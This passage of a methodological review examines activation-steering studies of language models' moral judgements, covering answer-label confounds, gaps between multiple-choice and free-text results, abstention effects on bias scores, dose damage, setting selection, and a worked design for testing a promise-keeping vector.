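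A badly estimated direction could explain the weak result, so Xu and Sun also used the model's own activations. For each situation, they recorded the final prompt token's activations at every layer under the instruction to apply a theory, then copied them into a run with the neutral instruction. The first token of the answer then had exactly the same probabilities as under the theory instruction, but the full response showed at most a tenth of that instruction's effect. The model can keep referring back to the words of an instruction as it writes, and changing one token's activations doesn't supply those words.

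### Naming a theory and reasoning from it

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports much stronger control over ethical theories. It tested three small open-weight models on dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used. Each model had to give a verdict and then a one-sentence explanation beginning "From a", followed by "deontology" or "utilitarianism". The score was the probability of "utilitarianism" at that point divided by the combined probability of both words.

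Their basic method weakens signals to internal units that they associate with the unwanted theory. The table gives the average score as a percentage:

| Model | No steering | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

When Yuan and colleagues steered three models towards utilitarianism, two moved as intended, but Vicuna moved away from it. A finer version of the method lets the user request a mixture of the two theories. On Llama, the average score stayed within 5 points of the requested percentage at all eleven settings.

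These figures show control over which theory the model names, which is easier to achieve than control over its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues selected the internal units by how closely their weights matched the model's output weights for the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", so their method partly targeted the words that the score counts. The model also gives its verdict before it names a theory, so steering could change the stated justification without changing how the model reached the verdict.

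Yuan and colleagues had people check whether the explanations matched the named theory, and they did in 81 of 100 responses from Llama and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. But the model writes the explanation after the name and can make it fit. A vector that controlled only the word "utilitarianism" could still produce utilitarian explanations, much as an instruction to defend that theory would.

In a further test, the model chose between never violating individual rights (option A) and maximising welfare (option B). The share of B answers rose from 0% to 100% as the requested utilitarian weight rose. Each principle kept the same letter throughout, so a push from the letter A to the letter B would have produced the same result.

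Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on activations for questions about five ethical frameworks, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue. Steering along the classifiers' directions changed the model's preference between answer positions A and B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. They give no figures, so the size of the change is unknown. A vector could also alter a model's moral views without improving its accuracy, so this result does not rule out such an effect.

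Their classifiers also gave inconsistent results when the same scenario was reworded, which suggests that the classifiers relied partly on wording. Xu and colleagues randomised which scenario came first in the utilitarian questions but don't describe doing so for the other frameworks. If A usually meant "acceptable" in those other questions, training could have made the directions encode the letter.

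### How far do the studies conflict?

Xu and Sun criticise Shi, as well as Yuan and colleagues, for naming an effect after one framing without using a competing framing as a control. But Xu and Sun's main result doesn't transfer directly to either study. They built their vectors by comparing an ethical theory with a neutral instruction, which leaves the shared request in the vector. Shi compared two framings, so anything common to both should largely cancel. The closest comparison is with the separating direction d, which had a real but limited effect at high doses.

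The studies also measure different things. Shi scores the first word of a verdict, while Xu and Sun score the reasons in a full response and ignore which action it recommends. In the antidote case, a vector could make a model approve of breaking the promise while it still discussed duties and welfare equally, which would change Shi's score a lot but not Xu and Sun's. A model could also keep its verdict but defend it with a different theory, as OLMo did when instructed to answer the cheating case as a Kantian.

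The prompts also differ. A rule-framed question already supplies a norm, so the vector only has to change how much that norm influences one word. Under Xu and Sun's neutral instruction, the model has to introduce the theory on its own and sustain it over several sentences. In their copying experiment, even a perfect match on the first token barely affected the reasoning that followed, which suggests why this is harder.

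A direct comparison would steer one model along Shi's direction, at positive and negative doses, and score both its verdicts and its explanations. The rule would need to permit the action in some dilemmas and forbid it in others, and each question would need to be asked once with "acceptable" and once with "unacceptable". If the direction controls reliance on rules, a dose towards rules should raise approval where the rule permits the action and lower it where the rule forbids it, and the explanations should refer to the rule more often in both cases.

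## What else can mislead a steering study of moral judgement?

A researcher can balance the answer labels, compare a vector with its rival and still draw the wrong conclusion. The effect may exist only in multiple-choice questions, or the vector may make the model stop answering. Some models' answers are too fixed to reveal an effect, and steering too strongly can damage the model. A researcher who tries many settings on a few dilemmas can also find an effect that isn't there.

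### Multiple choice and free text can disagree

Gao and colleagues, in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. They tested each vector on multiple-choice questions at a dose of 1, measuring how much it changed the gap between the two answer letters' log-probabilities. They also tested it on open-ended questions at doses up to 2. Three language models scored each response from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and Gao and colleagues used the median score.

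| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple choice | Change in written answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

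The two columns use different scales, so only their directions are comparable. The multiple-choice results alone suggest that the refusal vector works and the sycophancy vector doesn't. The written answers suggest the opposite, although the rise in sycophancy is clear only in the smaller model.

Answer letters don't explain the refusal result. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the refusal and hallucination vectors kept between 94% and 110% of their effect. A vector can therefore pass a test for letter confounds and still fail to change what the model writes. A ceiling effect is harder to rule out. If the models already refused nearly every question before steering, that would also explain why the scores from one judge, GPT-5.1, showed an average change in refusal of exactly zero, with an interval of zero width.

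Poor scoring is an unlikely explanation. Two annotators who didn't know the model or the dose independently scored 180 of the 918 responses. One of the study's authors, who also didn't know either, settled the 17 cases where the annotators differed by three points or more. The judges' median was within one point of the final human score for 81.7% of these responses, about as often as the two annotators were within one point of each other (82.2%).

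A steering vector might raise the probability of "B. Break the promise" without changing the model's written advice to the doctor. Testing the same vector on free-text decisions would reveal this.

### A lower score can mean fewer answers

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied this problem on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous. They might mention a grandmother and her son and ask who has a poor memory, without saying. The correct answer is that the text doesn't settle it, and BBQ scores the model's errors as

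score = share of questions where the model names a group × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

Suppose a model names a group on 90% of the questions, and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. If steering makes it name a group on only 45% of the questions, the score halves to 0.18, even though 70% of the answers that name a group still fit the stereotype.

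Li and colleagues built a vector from the difference between activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers and used it to reduce bias in five models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their data covered 28,824 questions in 11 categories. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't supply the answer, fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. For BBQ questions whose text does supply the answer, the score counts only responses that name a group. That score fell in 8 categories, by an average of 0.020 across all 11.

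Dividing the ambiguous score by the share of questions answered shows what happened among the answers that remained:

| Category | Names a group | Ambiguous score | Score among answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 97.9% → 65.2% | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Socioeconomic status | 89.2% → 54.2% | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.42 → 0.04 |
| Religion | 84.5% → 48.5% | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.09 → 0.15 |

For religion, the published score barely moved because the model answered less often but its answers fitted the stereotype more often, and the two changes cancelled out. For age and socioeconomic status, the remaining answers became less stereotyped. If the share of stereotyped answers had stayed the same in every category, less frequent answering would have lowered the ambiguous score by only 0.042 on average, compared with the observed drop of 0.143. Less frequent answering therefore explains some of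 the improvement on these questions, but not most of it.

There is better evidence that the vector suppresses answers in general. Li and colleagues tested 1,500 questions in six categories, all with the answer given in the text. Steering changed 20.8% of the responses to "unknown", which is wrong for these questions. The rate was 83.2% for religion and 32.8% for gender identity, but below 5% in the other four categories. An instruction to abstain can produce a similar improvement without steering. On ambiguous age questions, the instruction raised "unknown" answers from 2.1% to 23.4% and cut stereotyped answers from 52.1% to 32.4%.

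The problem depends on the model and the settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same method hardly changed how often the model answered, and the score on questions with a stated answer fell in all six categories tested. Across 99 configurations, changes in how often the model answered typically accounted for 4% of the change in stereotyped answers, but in 17% of configurations they accounted for more than half. Li and colleagues describe their main Qwen setting as a stress test.

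The same thing can happen with moral dilemmas. Suppose a model endorses breaking the promise 80% of the time, and a vector makes it decline to answer half the dilemmas without changing its other answers. If the researcher records each missing answer as 50% endorsement, as Scherrer and colleagues did, endorsement falls to 65% and the model seems more balanced. Reporting both the share of valid answers and the endorsement rate among them would show that the model's judgements hadn't changed.

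### Answers that never move

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors change a model's political answers (*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*). They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool for voters. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of political statements, and the tool ranks the parties by how closely they match the user's answers (*Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, 2024).

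Qwen-2.5-7B gave locked answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B on 95%. Averaging over all the statements would have made both models look almost unaffected by emotional steering. If steering moved the other 11% of Qwen's answers by 20 percentage points, for example, the average shift would be only 2.2 points. Hollbeck and colleagues therefore based their main result on Mistral-7B, whose emotion vectors passed their diagnostic and whose answers varied enough to measure a change. Positive emotions moved Mistral's answers to the left, and negative emotions to the right.

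A summary measure can also hide the effects of steering. Mistral's ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so a study that recorded only the ranking would have missed the changes in individual answers.

They also built a vector for the contrast between deontology and consequentialism. In Mistral, it moved answers on a test of moral reasoning in the expected direction, and the average stance changed almost linearly with the dose (correlation −0.97). The correlation shows that the trend was steady but doesn't measure its size. The vector had no detectable effect on answers to the political questionnaires or on Gemma's answers to the moral test.

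When a model strongly favours one answer (saturation), steering can change the logits without changing the answer. With an open-weight model, the researcher can measure the logit gap between the answers. It also helps to include dilemmas on which the unsteered model is nearly undecided, and to report how many answers change at any steering strength. The report should distinguish a model that answers "no" to every question from one whose answers are firm but vary between questions, because the two need different remedies.

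### When the dose damages the model

A large dose can drown out the dilemma itself. Take two dilemmas whose activations are at right angles, and add a steering vector of the same length at right angles to both. Without steering, the activations have a cosine of 0. At a dose of α, the cosine is

α² / (1 + α²),

which is 0.50 at a dose of 1, 0.94 at 4 and 0.98 at 8. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the dilemma, so the model may give one fixed answer or choose nearly at random.

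Li and colleagues measured this kind of damage in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the usual average-difference vector with one built from gradients, which show how small changes in the activations affect the options' logits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and exam accuracy is the share of correct answers on 400 MMLU questions.

| Dose | Perplexity, average difference | Exam accuracy, average difference | Perplexity, gradients | Exam accuracy, gradients |
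|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 54.5% | 11.6 | 54.5% |
| 2 | 14.6 | 53.5% | 11.9 | 53.8% |
| 4 | 22.6 | 52.5% | 12.3 | 53.8% |
| 8 | 101.3 | 42.5% | 12.8 | 53.8% |

At a dose of 4, perplexity had almost doubled with the usual vector, but exam accuracy had fallen by only 2 points, so someone who checked only the exam would have missed most of the damage. The doses are also larger than they look. Li and colleagues subtracted multiples of the activation's component along the vector, so a dose of 1 removes the component, while a dose of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Their main results on answering used a dose of 8, so some of the move to "unknown" may reflect a damaged model rather than a specific change in its willingness to answer.

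Damage from steering is easier to see in free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), steering summaries at high strength consistently made the text repetitive. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the steering effect, and no activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than the best-balanced prompting method without causing more side effects.

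Each response gets a score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance and for fluency, and the three scores are combined with a harmonic mean. A response with full marks for the concept and relevance but none for fluency gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A steering vector that produces incoherent text full of the right words therefore gets no credit.

A dose curve applies the same idea to a moral study. These invented results come from a test that includes clear-cut cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian:

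| Dose | Endorses breaking the promise | Correct on clear-cut cases | Coherent written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 31% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 44% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 52% | 70% | 71% |
| 8 | 50% | 51% | 12% |

Up to a dose of 2, endorsement rises while the other two measures hold nearly steady. At a dose of 8, the model picks the same letter every time. Because the labels are balanced, this gives an endorsement rate of 50%. A researcher who tested only doses of 0 and 8 could wrongly report that the vector had made the model evenly balanced about promises.

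### Choosing settings on the test questions

Suppose a researcher tests a vector that has no effect, using every combination of five layers, five doses and four prompts, or 100 settings in all. If each estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the errors are independent, the best setting will appear to move the answers by about 10 points. In practice, related settings have related errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but choosing the best setting always biases the estimate in the vector's favour.

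Li and colleagues chose their settings on one half of the question templates and tested them on the other half. Their results show how much selection can matter. For questions about sexual orientation, the chosen setting lowered the preference for stereotyped answers by 0.093, while choosing the best setting on the test half would have lowered it by 0.135. In four of the seven categories, the two ways of choosing gave the same result. Yang and colleagues chose each method's dose on the same English prompts they used to evaluate it, and acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic.

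Comparing a steering vector with random vectors helps avoid reporting noise as an effect, provided there are enough random vectors. On questions about religion, the steering vector did no better than random vectors (p = 0.20), and Li and colleagues note that without this control they would have reported a false effect. On questions about age, their vector did better than all 20 random vectors, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest possible with 20 random vectors. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, however large the effect.

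### Thousands of answers, few dilemmas

Huang's behavioural study has 1.35 million answers but at most 18 dilemmas per configuration. Repeating a dilemma gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers it, but little evidence of whether the same effect would appear on other dilemmas.

If a researcher tests D dilemmas and compares a steered answer with an unsteered one R times for each, the standard error of the average effect is

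SE = √(σ_d² / D + σ_r² / (D × R)).

Here σ_d is how much the true effect varies between dilemmas, and σ_r is the random variation in a single comparison. Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. The table uses a σ_d of 20 percentage points and a σ_r of 71, the value sampling produces when the model is evenly split.

| Dilemmas | Comparisons per dilemma | Total comparisons | Standard error (percentage points) |
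|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 4.7 |
| 180 | 100 | 18,000 | 1.6 |

Using ten times as many dilemmas cuts the standard error by two-thirds, but repeating the same dilemmas ten times as often barely reduces it. Treating all 18,000 comparisons on 18 dilemmas as independent would give a standard error of 0.5, which is about nine times too small.

Versions of one story are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues grouped cases about the same behaviour in the same setting when calculating their intervals, which widened them by 9% to 30% in the main analyses. The effect could be larger in a moral study that uses many versions of a few stories. Gao and colleagues' intervals also don't account for the possibility that a different set of training examples could have produced a different vector.

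### A worked design for one study

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a vector for keeping promises makes promises count for more in an open-weight model's judgements. The researcher writes 300 stories, each in two versions. In one version of the antidote story, the doctor has promised all five doses to the first patient, and in the other, the doctor has only planned to give them to that patient. Keeping the promise requires action in half the stories and inaction in the other half, so that a preference for inaction isn't mistaken for a preference for keeping promises.

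The researcher uses 150 stories to build the vector, 50 to choose the settings and 100 for the final test. Both versions of a story go into the same group. Each group includes some stories where the unsteered model favours keeping the promise, some where it favours breaking it and some where it is nearly undecided. Sorting stories this way is safe because it uses only the unsteered model's answers.

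**Building and freezing the vector.** The vector is the average difference between activations for answers that keep the promise and answers that break it. Each option appears equally often as A and as B, and equally often on the first and second line. The researcher then uses the 50 selection stories to plot a dose curve for a few layers. Following a rule written in advance, the researcher picks the setting with the largest effect among those that keep written answers coherent and answers to clear-cut cases correct. After that, the vector, layer, token position and dose stay fixed.

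The controls in the final test are the steering vector applied in reverse, 99 random vectors of the same length, and a vector built the same way for a rival value, such as preventing harm. With 99 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The researcher reads the logits directly instead of sampling the same multiple-choice answer thousands of times.

**Testing written answers.** The model also states its decision in free text, with the same steering vector and dose. Judges who don't know which condition a response came from classify it as keeping the promise, breaking it or making no commitment, and people check a random sample of these classifications. The study separately reports the share of responses that make no commitment.

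Gao and colleagues match four kinds of claim to the evidence each needs. The last column applies their table to this study.

| Claim | Evidence they recommend | Test in this study |
|---|---|---|
| The vector moves the target score | A comparison with random vectors of equal length, using the original answer encoding | Compare the effect with those of the 99 random vectors |
| The effect follows meaning, not the answer encoding | A frozen vector with reassigned labels and reordered lines, and tests of where the effect arises | Repeat the test with X and Y, both orders, and yes/no questions in both polarities |
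| The control is selective | Matched contexts that should respond differently | Compare the stories with and without a promise |
| The vector controls what the model writes | Open answers, scored independently of multiple choice | Compare the free-text decisions |

The researcher averages each version's logit gap over the answer arrangements, then subtracts the unsteered average from the steered one to get the steering effect. The main result is the effect in the version with a promise minus the effect in the version without one. The researcher computes the 95% interval by repeatedly resampling whole stories, and rebuilds the vector from resampled training stories to see how much the result depends on which ones were used.

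Suppose steering moves the logit gap towards the first patient by 1.2 when the doctor has made a promise and by 0.3 when there is none. The difference of 0.9 supports a selective effect if its interval excludes zero and it exceeds the differences that the random and rival vectors produce. If the gap moves by 1.2 in both versions, steering pushes the model towards the first patient whether or not there is a promise. If the difference appears in every multiple-choice format but not in the written decisions, the researcher can claim that steering controls how the model chooses between printed options, but not what advice it would give the doctor.
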